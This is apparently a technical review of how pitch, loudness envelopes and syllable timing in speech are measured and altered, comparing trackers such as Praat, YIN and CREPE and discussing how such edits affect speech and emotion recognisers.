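*Accurate short-term analysis of the fundamental frequency and the harmonics-to-noise ratio* (Boersma, 1993) describes the method built into Praat, a popular program for analysing speech. The method first corrects for the window that fades each frame in and out. Fading makes the autocorrelation, r, shrink as the lag grows, which favours short lags and therefore high pitches. In Boersma's example, a signal with an F0 of 140 Hz and a strong formant at 280 Hz had its highest peak in r at the formant's period. Dividing r by the window's autocorrelation, which shrinks in the same way, largely removes the bias.

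After this correction the peaks at one period and two periods are about equally high, so the method needs a reason to prefer the shorter one. Boersma gives each candidate a strength:

R = r(τ) − 0.01 · log₂(F_min · τ)

Here r is scaled so that a perfect match is 1, τ is in seconds, and F_min is the lowest pitch allowed. Doubling the lag lowers the strength by 0.01, so a 100 Hz candidate ranks above a 200 Hz candidate only if its peak is more than 0.01 higher.

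Noise can easily cause a difference of that size in one frame. The software therefore keeps several candidates for each frame, including "unvoiced", and looks for the path through them that has the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ (cost of each jump) − Σ (strength of each chosen candidate)

The path search removes isolated octave errors but can preserve long ones. With one of Boersma's suggested settings, each octave jump subtracts 0.2 from a path's score. If the wrong octave is stronger by 0.05 in a single frame, following it adds 0.05 but subtracts 0.4, for one jump down and one back, so the path stays at the right pitch. If the wrong octave is stronger by the same amount for ten frames in a row, following it adds 0.5, which exceeds the 0.4 penalty, and the contour drops an octave for a tenth of a second.

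Penalising jumps in pitch makes sense because a jump of one octave between frames 10 milliseconds apart is a rate of 100 octaves per second. *YIN, a fundamental frequency estimator for speech and music* (de Cheveigné and Kawahara, 2002) cites a human maximum of about 6 octaves per second and reports that the rate in the speech measured seldom exceeded 1.

Boersma tested the path search on a steady 206 Hz tone with noise 20 decibels weaker. With the octave penalty reduced to 0.001, 40% of frames were initially estimated at 103 Hz, and the path search corrected all of them. A steady tone is an easy case, and for most changing sounds Boersma expects the search to cope with errors in only about 10% of frames.

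### YIN

The method called YIN subtracts where autocorrelation multiplies:

d(τ) = Σ [x(j) − x(j + τ)]²

This difference is zero when the lag is exactly one period. Using it instead of autocorrelation matters most when a voice gets louder within a frame. The products at longer lags then grow, which biases autocorrelation towards lag 160 in the example above. The differences grow too, but a larger difference means a worse match, so the longer lag is not chosen. On a small set of recordings, this change alone cut gross errors (estimates more than 20% off) from 10.0% to 1.95%.

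YIN next divides each d(τ) by the average of d over all shorter lags. This removes the useless perfect match at lag zero and reduces the errors caused by formants. YIN then takes the shortest lag at which the result dips below a threshold such as 0.1. If the dip is 0.06 at lag 80 and 0.04 at lag 160, it picks 80, even though the other dip is deeper. These two steps reduced gross errors to 0.78%. Interpolating between samples and searching for a more reliable estimate nearby in time reduced them to 0.50%.

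De Cheveigné and Kawahara then compared methods on four speech collections whose true pitch they took from a laryngograph, a device that measures vocal fold contact through electrodes on the throat. YIN averaged 1.03% gross errors and Praat's autocorrelation method averaged 5.1%. But they had switched off Praat's path search and voicing decisions to compare the basic estimates, and they searched an unusually wide range of 40 to 800 Hz, so the test is weak evidence of how often Praat makes octave errors in normal use.

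YIN remains a common reference point. Mauch and Dixon's *PYIN* replaced YIN's single threshold with a distribution of thresholds. *PitchBench* (2026) uses YIN as a baseline in testing how well audio language models recognize pitch.

### Neural trackers

Neural trackers learn from recordings labelled with the correct pitch. Kim, Salamon and colleagues (2018) trained one, CREPE, that works directly on the waveform. According to *Cross-domain Neural Pitch and Periodicity Estimation* (2023), which introduces a successor, PENN, CREPE takes 1,024 samples at a time and scores 360 possible pitches spaced 20 cents apart. (A cent is a hundredth of a semitone, and an octave has 12 semitones.) It then averages the pitches around the highest score.

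*SwiftF0* (Nieradzik, 2025) compared several trackers on clean audio and on audio with household noise 10 decibels weaker than the signal. The table shows how often each tracker's estimate was within 50 cents of the true pitch. The octave error rates are approximate conversions of Nieradzik's scores and include other very large errors.

| Tracker | Within 50 cents, clean | Within 50 cents, noisy | Octave errors, clean | Octave errors, noisy |
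|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praat | 89.2% | 83.6% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| pYIN | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| CREPE | 70.9% | 72.3% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| PENN | 85.4% | 72.2% | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| SwiftF0 | 90.1% | 89.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Neural pitch trackers are not always more accurate than older methods. Praat's method from 1993 was more accurate than CREPE on clean audio, and PENN made more octave errors than Praat in noise. SwiftF0, Nieradzik's own tracker, did best, but only one of the three test sets was speech, and it was synthetic Mandarin from the same generator that had supplied some of SwiftF0's training data. The results don't show which tracker would do best on angry English speech recorded at home.

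### Voicing, noise and creaky voice

A tracker must also decide whether each frame has a pitch. Praat tends to label a frame unvoiced if its best autocorrelation peak is below a threshold, such as 0.4, or if the frame is very quiet compared with the rest of the recording. Software using YIN can judge how nearly the sound repeats from the depth of the dip.

In noise, these voicing measures can be too low or too high. *Robust Pitch Estimation and Tracking for Speakers Based on Subband Encoding* (2026) shows examples in which one tracker found the right pitch while its voicing measure was close to zero, and another gave a wrong pitch while its measure was at the maximum. Background voices are especially difficult because they have pitches of their own. *Harmonic Summation-Based Robust Pitch Estimation in Noisy and Reverberant Environments* (2025) uses the pattern of harmonics and the continuity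 of pitch over time to reduce such errors.

Longer frames make pitch estimates less sensitive to noise but blur fast changes. A reliable estimate needs at least two periods of the lowest pitch. Praat uses three, which is 40 milliseconds when the minimum pitch is 75 Hz. The 25-millisecond frames common for MFCCs are too short for a minimum that low.

In creaky voice, common at the ends of English sentences, the vocal folds open at long and often irregular intervals, so the sound may have no single correct F0. De Cheveigné and Kawahara left irregular voicing out of their tests for this reason, although they thought it probably still carried intonation. Boersma did measure regular creak at 16 Hz, but software with a minimum of 75 Hz will either leave a gap or give a wrong pitch. Low published error rates therefore apply mainly to stretches of speech where pitch is well defined, and emotional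 speech may contain more stretches where it isn't.

### Semitones, summaries and jitter

People hear pitch in ratios. Going from 100 to 110 Hz sounds like about the same step as going from 200 to 220 Hz, so researchers usually convert F0 to semitones:

semitones = 12 · log₂(F0 / reference)

Both of those steps are 1.65 semitones. Raising every frequency in a contour by 25% raises its mean by 3.86 semitones but leaves its range in semitones unchanged. Its range in hertz grows, so a voice that moved between 150 and 250 Hz, a range of 100 Hz, now moves between 187.5 and 312.5 Hz, a range of 125 Hz. Whether a uniform pitch shift changes the range that a classifier receives therefore depends on whether that range is measured in hertz or semitones.

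Common summaries of a pitch contour are the mean, the range, and the average slopes of rises and falls. A rise from 200 to 225 Hz in 0.2 seconds has a slope of about 10 semitones a second. Octave errors affect some of these summaries much more than others. Suppose a voice holds 200 Hz for 100 frames, and a tracker reports 100 Hz in ten of them. The mean falls by 1.2 semitones, but the range between the lowest and highest values grows from 0 to 12 semitones. The eGeMAPS set instead uses the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles, which stays at 0 in this example.

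Jitter measures how much the length of one vocal fold cycle differs from the next:

jitter = mean of |T(i) − T(i + 1)| / mean of T(i)

Successive cycles of 5.00, 5.05, 4.95 and 5.00 milliseconds differ by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05 milliseconds, which gives a jitter of 1.3%. At 16,000 samples a second, one sample lasts 0.0625 milliseconds, or 1.25% of a 5-millisecond cycle. Software that rounds each cycle to a whole number of samples can therefore add about as much jitter as there is to measure. An ordinary pitch contour can't be used to measure jitter because each of its values averages over several cycles.

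### Arousal, valence and tone

Mean pitch is one of the better-established signs of arousal. Kaloga and Kodrasi (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Emotion Recognition*, review studies that link higher mean pitch with anger, fear and excitement, and lower mean pitch with boredom. They add that most of these experiments are small and that findings on sadness conflict. This may be because "sadness" covers both quiet resignation and sobbing, which differ greatly in arousal.

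Aroused speakers tend to push air harder through tenser vocal folds, and both the added pressure and the tension raise F0. Happiness and anger both involve high arousal, so mean pitch is little help in telling them apart.

Some cues to valence are in the spectral envelope rather than in pitch. Smiling changes the shape and length of the vocal tract, which shifts the formants. *Even violins can cry* simulates this by warping the spectral envelope, and cites earlier experiments in which listeners heard English speech altered this way as more smiling and generally more positive. Warping the envelope does not change F0, so it can make a voice sound more pleasant without altering its pitch contour.

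Tone languages also use pitch to distinguish words. In Mandarin, "mi" with a high, level pitch can mean "to squint", while "mi" with a low, dipping pitch can mean "rice". The pitch contour combines these tones with the intonation of the sentence. *Song Is More Memorable Than Speech Prosody* prepared Mandarin contours that kept the sentence's intonation but not the syllables' tones. A pitch tracker does not separate the two, so a Mandarin sentence with many falling tones may have steep falls in its contour even if the speaker is calm. Raising the whole contour keeps the shapes of the tones, but flattening it removes information about the words.

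Listeners' familiarity with a language also affects how they judge emotion in a voice. *Algorithmic voice transformations reveal the phonological basis of language-familiarity effects* applied identical changes to Japanese and French voices to make them sound happy, sad or afraid, so differences in how Japanese and French speakers express emotion cannot explain the effect.

### Changing pitch while keeping the words

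Playing a recording faster raises its pitch, but it also shortens the words and shifts the formants upward. Three families of methods avoid some or all of these side effects.

PSOLA, short for pitch-synchronous overlap-add, edits the waveform directly. The software marks each cycle of the voice, cuts out a faded piece about two cycles long around every mark, and overlaps the pieces at a new spacing. In the 200 Hz voice, the marks are 80 samples apart. Placing the pieces 64 samples apart raises the pitch to 250 Hz. One second then needs 250 pieces instead of 200, so the software uses some twice. Each piece keeps the resonances of the original vocal tract, so the formants stay roughly where they were. The method depends on correct marks, so octave errors or creaky voice can make the result rough.

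Some vocoders use the source-filter model. They estimate F0, the spectral envelope and the amount of noise in each frame, then rebuild the sound with a new F0 and the original envelope. In terms of S(f) = E(f) × H(f), the edit changes the source E and keeps the filter H the same. The quality depends on estimating the envelope without traces of the original harmonics. This is difficult for high voices because their harmonics are far apart and reveal the envelope at only a few frequencies.

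A phase vocoder changes pitch without relying on a model of the voice. It takes the Fourier transform of overlapping frames and compares the phases of neighbouring frames to find the exact frequency of each component. It can then space the frames further apart and adjust their phases, which makes the recording longer at the same pitch. To raise pitch by 25%, the software stretches the recording to 1.25 times its length and plays it 1.25 times as fast. This restores the original duration but raises every frequency by 25%, so a formant at 500 Hz moves to 625 Hz.

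A basic phase vocoder shifts the formants along with the pitch, so it changes MFCCs a lot. A factor of 1.25 moves the formants slightly further than the average difference between men's and women's vocal tracts. Many programs prevent this by estimating the spectral envelope before the shift and restoring it afterward. The MFCCs still change a little, as they do with PSOLA, because the harmonics fall differently into the narrow low-frequency bands. If a system makes an error after an edit described only as a "pitch shift", shifted formants may be the cause.

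### Listening experiments

Ponsot, Burred and colleagues (2018), in *Cracking the social code of speech prosody using reverse correlation*, studied pitch contours without choosing in advance which ones to test. They recorded one man and one woman saying "bonjour", flattened the pitch, and then shifted it randomly at six points in the word. The shifts had a standard deviation of 70 cents and were limited to 154 cents (about 9%). A further fixed shift of 20 cents made one voice in each pair slightly higher than the other.

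In each trial, a listener heard two versions and chose the more dominant speaker (21 listeners) or the more trustworthy one (23 listeners). Each listener judged about 700 pairs in each of two sessions. Subtracting the average contour of the rejected versions from that of the chosen ones shows which pitch movements influenced the choices. Listeners tended to judge a voice as more dominant when its pitch was lower and fell gradually over both syllables, and as more trustworthy when its pitch rose quickly on the second syllable. Results were similar for male and female listeners.

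Ponsot and colleagues then applied these contours to new recordings and asked new groups of 21 and 19 people to rate them. The dominance contour made speakers sound more dominant, even on two-syllable words other than "bonjour". Lowering the mean pitch without the falling shape had a smaller effect, so the timing of the pitch movement mattered as well as the average pitch. The trustworthiness contour did not significantly raise ratings, and the opposite contour lowered them only for "bonjour". *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* also reports mixed results for pitch across languages and methods, so the dominance result looks much more solid than the trustworthiness result.

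Neither trait is an emotion, but the experiment shows that changing only the pitch, by less than two semitones, can change listeners' judgements. A classifier that receives only the mean and range of the pitch would miss the part of the effect that depends on when the pitch falls.

The method shows what listeners expect, which may differ from what speakers do. In a preliminary test, five people chose which of two versions of "vraiment" ("really") sounded more like a question, and their choices revealed a clear rise in pitch at the end. Yet *CLEESE*, which describes the software behind these experiments, cites an analysis of 216 real questions in which yes-or-no questions most often ended with a fall in pitch.

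Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states*, changed people's voices while they were talking. About 100 participants (Science Friday, *The Emotive Power of Voice*) read a short story aloud and heard themselves through headphones, without knowing that software was making them sound happier, sadder or more afraid. Other listeners took the altered voices for natural expressions of those emotions. Most of the speakers didn't notice the change, and their mood moved towards the emotion in the altered voice, as measured by questionnaires and skin conductance.

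The software, which *DAVID* describes, combines pitch shifts with filtering of the spectrum, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from pitch. It does show that speakers can be poor at noticing edits to their own voices. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* can't isolate the effect of pitch either, because it varied pitch, loudness and duration together in 880 pairs for each of 20 listeners.

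### Why speech recognisers tolerate pitch changes better

In a non-tonal language such as English, a speech recogniser has to produce the same transcript for a deep voice and a high one, so training on many speakers teaches it to discount pitch. An emotion recogniser learns from labels that partly reflect pitch, so using pitch helps it predict them.

The early word recognition results support the first half of this argument. Davis and Mermelstein's system recognised nearly all of its test words from MFCCs, so a system can recognise English words with very little pitch information, at least from a small vocabulary. De Cheveigné and Kawahara add that adding F0 as an input to recognisers had only limited success. They attribute this partly to unreliable trackers, so it is weaker evidence that pitch adds little.

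Modern recognisers are a harder case because they can detect pitch. With 80 mel bands up to 8,000 Hz, the bands near 1,000 Hz are about 53 Hz apart, so the harmonics of a 200 Hz voice show up separately. These networks have to learn to ignore the harmonics, and they may do so less well at pitches that were rare in training. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues found that WavLM's features vary most along a direction that tracks pitch, so an emotion classifier built on those features can easily use pitch.

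The difference in tolerance is therefore likely to be largest for a moderate pitch shift that leaves the formants in place. It should shrink if the edit also moves the formants, since these help to distinguish words. In Mandarin, a flattened contour can make a speech recogniser confuse words even if the formants are unchanged.

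## How energy envelopes are measured and reshaped

The energy envelope is the slow rise and fall of a sound's strength. A pitch contour leaves this out, since a murmur and a shout can have the same pitch. *The Role of Rhythm in Speech and Language Rehabilitation* illustrates the envelope with the phrase "Happy birthday to you", which has six bursts, one for each syllable. Editing an envelope only requires multiplying the sound's samples, and many phones and conferencing programs do this before a recogniser receives the sound.

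### Energy, decibels and loudness

The usual measure of a frame's strength is its root-mean-square (RMS) energy:

RMS = √( Σ x(n)² / N )

Squaring the N samples stops the positive and negative halves of the wave from cancelling. Decibels then express the result as a ratio:

level = 20 · log₁₀(RMS / reference)

Doubling the amplitude adds 6 decibels, and multiplying it by ten adds 20. In a digital recording, the reference is generally the largest value the file can hold, so levels are negative and don't measure how loud the speaker was in the room.

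Perceived loudness also depends on how the energy spreads over frequency. Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016), in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS)*, approximate it from the energies M(b) of 26 mel bands:

loudness = Σ (w(b) · M(b))^(1/3), summed over b = 1 to 26

The weights w(b) reflect the ear's sensitivity at each frequency. If all the weights are 1, eight units of energy in one band give a loudness of 2, while one unit in each of eight bands gives a loudness of 8. A hiss therefore scores higher than a whistle of equal energy, and listeners also tend to find it louder. Eyben and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of measure follows emotion more closely than plain energy does.

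An envelope also depends on the length of sound the software averages. A voice at 100 Hz has a cycle of 10 milliseconds, so averaging over 3 milliseconds shows the separate pulses of the vocal folds, while averaging over 300 milliseconds merges neighbouring syllables. If a sound starts instantly, its measured envelope takes 20 milliseconds to reach full strength with a 20-millisecond average and 200 milliseconds with a 200-millisecond average, so two programs can give different values for the abruptness of the same onset. The eGeMAPS set averages each frame's value with those of its two neighbours, which slightly blurs the fastest onsets.

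### Level, range and shape

A system can use the envelope's overall level, the range between its loud and quiet parts, or the shape of its rises and falls. The eGeMAPS set measures these as the mean loudness, the distance between the 20th and 80th percentiles of loudness, and the slopes of the rising and falling parts. It also includes the number of loudness peaks per second.

Playing a recording backwards leaves its level and range unchanged but turns every rise into a fall. A piano note that starts abruptly and dies away becomes one that swells and suddenly stops.

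The loudness statistics in eGeMAPS cover the whole recording, including pauses, whereas the pitch statistics cover only voiced frames. Adding one second of silence to a two-second recording therefore lowers its mean loudness by a third, although the voice hasn't changed.

Shimmer measures much finer variation. It is the average difference in amplitude between one vocal fold cycle and the next, divided by the average amplitude. Cycles with amplitudes of 1.00, 1.04, 0.98 and 1.00 differ by 0.04, 0.06 and 0.02, which gives a shimmer of about 4%. Turning up the volume does not change this ratio, but noise and echoes do.

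### Why overall level is a weak cue

In open air, a sound's level falls by about 6 decibels with each doubling of distance. A voice 10 centimetres from a microphone is picked up about 20 decibels stronger than the same voice at one metre, which is roughly the difference between talking and shouting. Microphones also differ in sensitivity. Many devices add automatic gain control, which turns quiet input up and loud input down. Slow gain control mainly removes level differences between sentences, while fast gain control also evens out the syllables.

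Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *BERSting at the Screams*, asked 98 actors to record themselves at home on smartphones. The actors spoke and shouted short phrases with the phone in 19 positions, including in a pocket, in a bag and on the far side of a wall. Intensity rose with shouting and fell with distance, so a moderate value could come from a calm speaker nearby or a distant shout. Pitch was more dependable, as it was higher for shouting at every position. Shimmer depended more on the phone's position than on whether the actor shouted, though Tuttösí and colleagues contradict themselves on whether it rose or fell with distance.

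Level normalisation removes this uncertainty by rescaling every recording to the same peak or the same RMS energy. It also removes the real difference in level between a speaker's quiet and loud recordings. It preserves each recording's range in decibels, the timing of its rises and falls, and the balance between low and high frequencies.

Both kinds of rescaling can set speech at the wrong level. With peak normalisation, a click with twice the amplitude of the loudest speech leaves the speech 6 decibels lower than it would be without the click. RMS normalisation makes speech too loud when a recording contains long pauses. If half of the recording is silent, its RMS level is 3 decibels below that of the speech alone, so the software turns the speech up by an extra 3 decibels.

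### Gain and compression

Gain multiplies every sample by the same number, so it adds the same number of decibels to every frame. A compressor reduces only what exceeds a threshold T. With a ratio of 2:1, a frame whose level L is above T comes out at

L′ = T + (L − T) / 2

The table applies both to three frames of speech, with a threshold of −30 decibels.

| Processing | Quiet frame | Middle frame | Loud frame | Range |
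|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30 dB | −20 dB | −10 dB | 20 dB |
| Gain of 6 dB | −24 dB | −14 dB | −4 dB | 20 dB |
| 2:1 compression | −30 dB | −25 dB | −20 dB | 10 dB |
| 2:1 compression, then gain of 10 dB | −20 dB | −15 dB | −10 dB | 10 dB |

Compression halves the range, and no later change in volume can restore it. It also halves the slopes, so a rise of 20 decibels in a tenth of a second becomes a rise of 10. The extra gain in the last row returns the loudest frame to its original level, but it also raises background noise at −50 decibels to −40, because that noise is below the threshold and the compressor doesn't reduce it.

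As with pitch, the effect of a change in level depends on the units. Doubling the amplitude quadruples the energy. The range in decibels stays the same, but the eGeMAPS loudness formula applies a cube root, so mean loudness, loudness range and loudness slopes all grow by a factor of 1.59. Among the loudness measures, only ratios, such as the standard deviation divided by the mean, are unchanged.

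Real compressors take time to react. If one needs 20 milliseconds to turn the sound down, the start of a sudden syllable gets through at full strength and stands out more than before. *Modeling the effects of dynamic range compression on signals in noise* (2020) also proves, for an idealised compressor, that added noise always weakens the compression of the speech. When the noise is stronger than the speech, the noise sets the gain, and the speech keeps nearly its original range.

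### How much of speech the envelope carries

Shannon, Zeng and colleagues (1995), in *Speech Recognition with Primarily Temporal Cues*, tested how well people understand speech from envelopes. They split recordings into one to four frequency bands, measured each band's envelope, and used it to control the strength of noise in that band. The result, noise-vocoded speech, has no harmonics and only a trace of the formants.

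Eight people with normal hearing identified consonants, vowels and the words in simple sentences. With three bands, they recognised about 90% of the words. Two bands conveyed over 90% of the information about voicing, which separates "b" from "p", and about manner, which separates "b" from "m". Listeners kept getting better at identifying where the mouth closes, which separates "b" from "d", as more bands were added. They had 8 to 10 hours of practice, so someone hearing such speech for the first time would probably do worse.

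Shannon and colleagues also varied how much they smoothed the envelopes. Listeners understood speech as well when the envelopes kept fluctuations up to 50 Hz as when they kept those up to 500 Hz, but a limit of 16 Hz lowered scores for consonants and sentences. A speech recogniser that takes 100 frames a second can represent fluctuations up to 50 Hz, so it keeps about as much of the envelope as these listeners needed.

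Loizou and Dorman dispute the idea that listeners relied mainly on timing. Because the relative strengths of three or four bands also form a crude spectrum, they argue that speech may need little frequency detail. They compared ordinary four-band speech with a version that assigned the envelopes to the bands in reverse order, which keeps the timing but scrambles the spectrum. Either way, one envelope for the whole sound is not enough, since scores with a single band were much lower.

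Smith, Delgutte and Oxenham (2002), in *Chimaeric sounds reveal dichotomies in auditory perception*, set the envelope against the rest of the signal. Within a frequency band, a sound is the product of a slow envelope a(t) and a rapid oscillation called the fine structure:

s(t) = a(t) · cos φ(t)

Researchers took the envelope, a(t), from one sound and the fine structure, cos φ(t), from another in each of 1 to 64 bands, then added the bands together. Six people took part in each test. When the envelopes came from a sentence and the fine structure from noise, four bands were enough for listeners to recognise over 85% of the words. When the envelopes and fine structure came from different sentences, listeners almost always heard words from only one. With eight or more bands, they heard the sentence that supplied the envelopes and recognised over 80% of its words.

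Melodies gave the opposite result. Listeners heard the tune in the fine structure with up to 32 bands, and the tune in the envelopes dominated only at 48 and 64 bands. Someone could therefore replace the words of a sound while keeping much of its pitch. In Mandarin, this would combine one sentence's consonants and vowels with another's tones because, as *The Role of Temporal Envelope and Fine Structure* notes, fine structure is important for hearing tones.

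With only one or two bands, the fine structure carried the words better than the envelope did. One reason is that the ear's filters are narrower than these bands and can turn fine structure back into envelopes. *On the dichotomy in auditory perception* examines this effect, along with distortions from the filters that Smith and colleagues used.

These results help explain why crude amplitude editing often leaves speech intelligible. Turning the volume up and down multiplies all the bands by the same curve, so their relative strengths at each moment don't change. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which even clipping, which flattens the overall envelope, had little effect on how well people understood speech.

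### Loudness, onsets and vocal effort in emotion

Aroused speakers tend to be louder. Kaloga and Kodrasi trained classifiers on six emotion datasets in four languages and found that a loudness measure ranked close to pitch among the most useful features. RMS energy was also in the top 16 of 65. Five of the datasets were acted and the sixth contained induced emotions. If the microphone stayed at a steady distance, as is usual in such recordings, sound level would be a better guide to emotion there than on a phone that people carry from room to room.

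Onsets may also matter. Eyben and colleagues expect the vocal folds and mouth to move quickly when a speaker is aroused and slowly when the speaker is peaceful. Quick movements should make the envelope rise more steeply, but Eyben and colleagues offer this as a reasonable expectation, not a finding.

Greater vocal effort raises the level and flattens the spectral tilt. When the vocal folds press together more firmly, they stay closed for more of each cycle, which weakens the lowest harmonic relative to the next. The alpha ratio in eGeMAPS measures the tilt by comparing the energy at 50–1,000 Hz with the energy at 1,000–5,000 Hz.

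Suppose a quiet voice has 100 units of energy in the lower frequency range and 1 in the upper, a difference of 20 decibels. A shout might have 1,000 and 100, a difference of 10 decibels. Turning up the quiet recording by 10 decibels gives 1,000 and 10. The lower range now matches the shout, but the difference between the ranges is still 20 decibels, and the pitch and formants remain those of a quiet voice. A person would hear quiet speech played loudly, but a system that relied mostly on level could mistake it for high arousal.

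Boosting a recording's high frequencies would bring its spectrum closer to that of a shout. *Robustness spectral tilt*, from the voice analysis software company audEERING, reports how boosting either low or high frequencies affects arousal predictions when the overall level is kept the same where possible. Each model's score measures how closely its predictions agree with listeners' ratings, and a perfect score is 1. Boosting high frequencies changed the scores of four large speech models by between −0.07 and +0.04, depending on the model and dataset. The changes were larger for a convolutional network without speech pre-training, whose score rose by 0.10 on one dataset and fell by 0.12 on another. Pre-training on large amounts of speech seems to reduce the effect, but the tests altered only the spectral tilt. An edit that also raised the pitch and level might have a larger effect.

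### What amplitude processing does to recognisers

The home recordings by Tuttösí and colleagues show how much recognition can worsen when level, distance and vocal effort all vary. The table gives word error rates for three of the five speech recognisers they tested.

| Recogniser | Phone near body | Phone outside room | Spoken | Shouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper turbo | 22.4% | 45.3% | 23.3% | 37.4% |
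| NeMo FastConformer | 33.7% | 53.4% | 31.4% | 52.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 65.3% | 92.9% | 61.6% | 94.8% |

The phrases were nonsense, such as "birds make new jingles", so context could not help and all the error rates are high. The comparisons within each row are more informative than the rates themselves. Shouting gave the microphone a stronger signal but raised the error rate, probably because it also moved the pitch and formants away from those of ordinary training speech.

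One emotion recognition model, which chose among four emotions, labelled most of the recordings as anger. Another became worse at recognising low-arousal emotions and better at recognising most high-arousal ones when the actors shouted, which Tuttösí and colleagues think may reflect sensitivity to intensity. However, the models were scored against the emotions the researchers asked the actors to express, and no listeners checked those labels, so a shouted "neutral" phrase may not sound neutral to anyone.

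Smaller changes are a fairer test, because people should barely notice them. In *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023) changed the gain by 1 or 2 decibels and clipped 0.1 to 0.3% of a recording, among other subtle edits, and required at least 95% of predictions to stay the same. For a simulated bad phone line, with a compressor, a low-quality codec and noise, they required only 50%. None of the eleven models passed every test, and each passed between 26% and 69% of the robustness tests. Those pass rates also cover changes in microphones, rooms and background sounds, so they don't isolate the effect of compression or clipping.

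Clipping occurs when a signal exceeds the largest value that a device can represent, which cuts off the peaks of the waves. It lowers the energy of the loudest frames and adds new high-frequency components, so a clipped calm voice may resemble a more forceful one to a system that measures tilt. *Automatic Quality Control and Enhancement for Voice-Based Remote Parkinson's Disease Detection* (2019) limited recordings to between 10% and 80% of their original peak, and found that heavier clipping made the disease harder to detect. That task depends on small irregularities in the voice, so the result is better evidence of how clipping affects measures such as shimmer than of how it affects word recognition.

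A large gain can cause clipping too. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), a set of tests for speech recognisers, includes gains of 10 to 40 times (20 to 32 decibels). Speech that peaks at a tenth of the maximum amplitude reaches the maximum after a gain of 10, so a gain of 40 would clip it heavily in an ordinary audio file.

Background noise fills the pauses in speech and narrows the energy range. When Derington and colleagues added white noise at a hundredth of the speech's power, one large model changed 18% of its "anger" labels to "neutral" and 10% to "sadness". The narrower range may have contributed, though noise also alters the spectrum. *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation* (2021) found that emotion recognisers were extremely brittle to many kinds of noise, including some that did not change how people judged the emotion.

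Noise suppression increases the difference in level between speech and background noise. If speech is at −20 decibels and the background at −50, lowering the background to −70 widens the gap from 30 to 50 decibels. This can make onsets appear steeper in an emotion recogniser's measurements. The software can also misclassify a soft "f" or the faint end of a word as noise and remove sound that a speech recogniser needs.

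### Detecting speech by its energy

Most voice systems try to pass on only the parts of a recording that contain speech. The simplest detector compares each frame's level with the background and accepts the frame if

level > background level + margin

If the background is −60 decibels and the margin is 15, the detector's threshold is −45. A door slam at −20 passes, while a soft "f" at −50 does not. Engineers usually add a minimum duration to reject clicks and a short delay before the detector closes to keep the ends of words. A barking dog or a burst of music still passes, because energy measures the amount of sound and not its type.

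A lower threshold catches whispers and distant speakers but admits more noise. A fixed threshold can also fail when the microphone's gain changes. An extra 20 decibels of gain lifts the background in this example to −40, and the detector then stays open all the time. A detector that keeps updating its estimate of the background can adjust to a change in gain or a steady fan, but not to sounds that come and go.

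Newer detectors are neural networks that also use the pattern of the spectrum, so they reject many more sounds. They still make mistakes on difficult recordings. Tuttösí and colleagues used an automatic detector to separate the three versions of each phrase in a recording, but people had to listen to every clip and split some by hand.

Any sound that passes the detector reaches a recogniser that may be unable to label it as non-speech. A speech recogniser can produce text from a sound without words, and an emotion recogniser can treat the sound as part of the voice. When Derington and colleagues added a single cough to each recording, one large model changed 37% of its "neutral" labels to "happiness", possibly because it mistook coughing for laughter.

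## How syllable timing is measured and altered

The energy envelope of speech rises and falls about once per syllable, so software can use it to measure how fast someone speaks, how long they pause and how evenly they space their syllables. Timing depends less on the microphone than loudness does, because changing the volume doesn't change when syllables occur. But software has to find the syllables first, and it often miscounts them.

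### Finding syllables without a transcript

Nearly every syllable contains a vowel, and vowels are usually louder than the consonants around them. A simple syllable detector therefore smooths the energy envelope and counts peaks that rise at least a few decibels above the dips on either side. *The theta-syllable* puts the main fluctuations of speech energy between 3 and 12 per second, so the smoothing can remove much faster ones. These fluctuations are not periodic, so the detector can't rely on a regular beat.

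Software can estimate the number of syllables by counting energy peaks or unbroken stretches of voicing, and eGeMAPS includes both counts. Counting voiced stretches works for "papa" but misses a syllable in "mama", where the voicing never stops. Energy peaks work better for "mama" because closing the lips weakens the sound. However, the two vowels in "being" can merge into a single peak, and a loud "s" can add an extra one. Counting only voiced peaks excludes the "s", but it also excludes every syllable of a whisper.

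Echoes make the dips in loudness between syllables shallower. In the room described earlier, where sound fades by about 1 decibel every 10 milliseconds, a 50-millisecond gap between syllables produces a dip of only about 5 decibels.

These methods need no knowledge of the language. *The Amplitude Modulation Structure of Japanese Infant- and Child-Directed Speech* used only the amplitude envelope to compare Japanese parents' speech with speech in European languages, and found fluctuations in very similar frequency ranges.

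### Finding syllables with a transcript

Forced alignment starts with a transcript. A pronunciation dictionary converts the words into a sequence of speech sounds, and an acoustic model scores how well each frame of audio fits each sound. The software then finds the boundaries that give the best total score while keeping the sounds in order. Apple's wake word detector uses a similar calculation, but an aligner also records when each sound begins.

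Forced alignment is called "forced" because the aligner has to place every sound in the transcript. If a speaker shortens "probably" to "probly", the aligner still gives the missing syllable a few frames. If a speech recogniser supplied the transcript and got a word wrong, the aligner times the wrong word. Some boundaries, such as the one between "w" and a vowel, have no exact position because the mouth moves smoothly from one sound to the next.

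Researchers who need reliable syllable boundaries may mark them by hand. In *The importance of temporal-fine structure to perceive time-compressed speech*, Gransier, Peeters and Wouters (2023) did this for 60 Dutch sentences. They chose clearly spoken recordings partly because these are easier to divide into syllables.

### Rate, pauses and variability

Speaking rate is the number of syllables divided by the total time, including pauses. Articulation rate leaves the pauses out, and pause share is the fraction of the total time that they take up. Someone who says 12 syllables in 4 seconds, with 1 second of pauses, has a speaking rate of 3 syllables a second, an articulation rate of 4 and a pause share of 25%. The three measures are linked:

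speaking rate = articulation rate × (1 − pause share)

The last two measures depend on what counts as a pause. Closing the lips for a "p" produces a short silence, so software usually ignores silences shorter than a minimum length, often around a fifth or a quarter of a second. Changing this minimum changes the articulation rate measured for the same recording.

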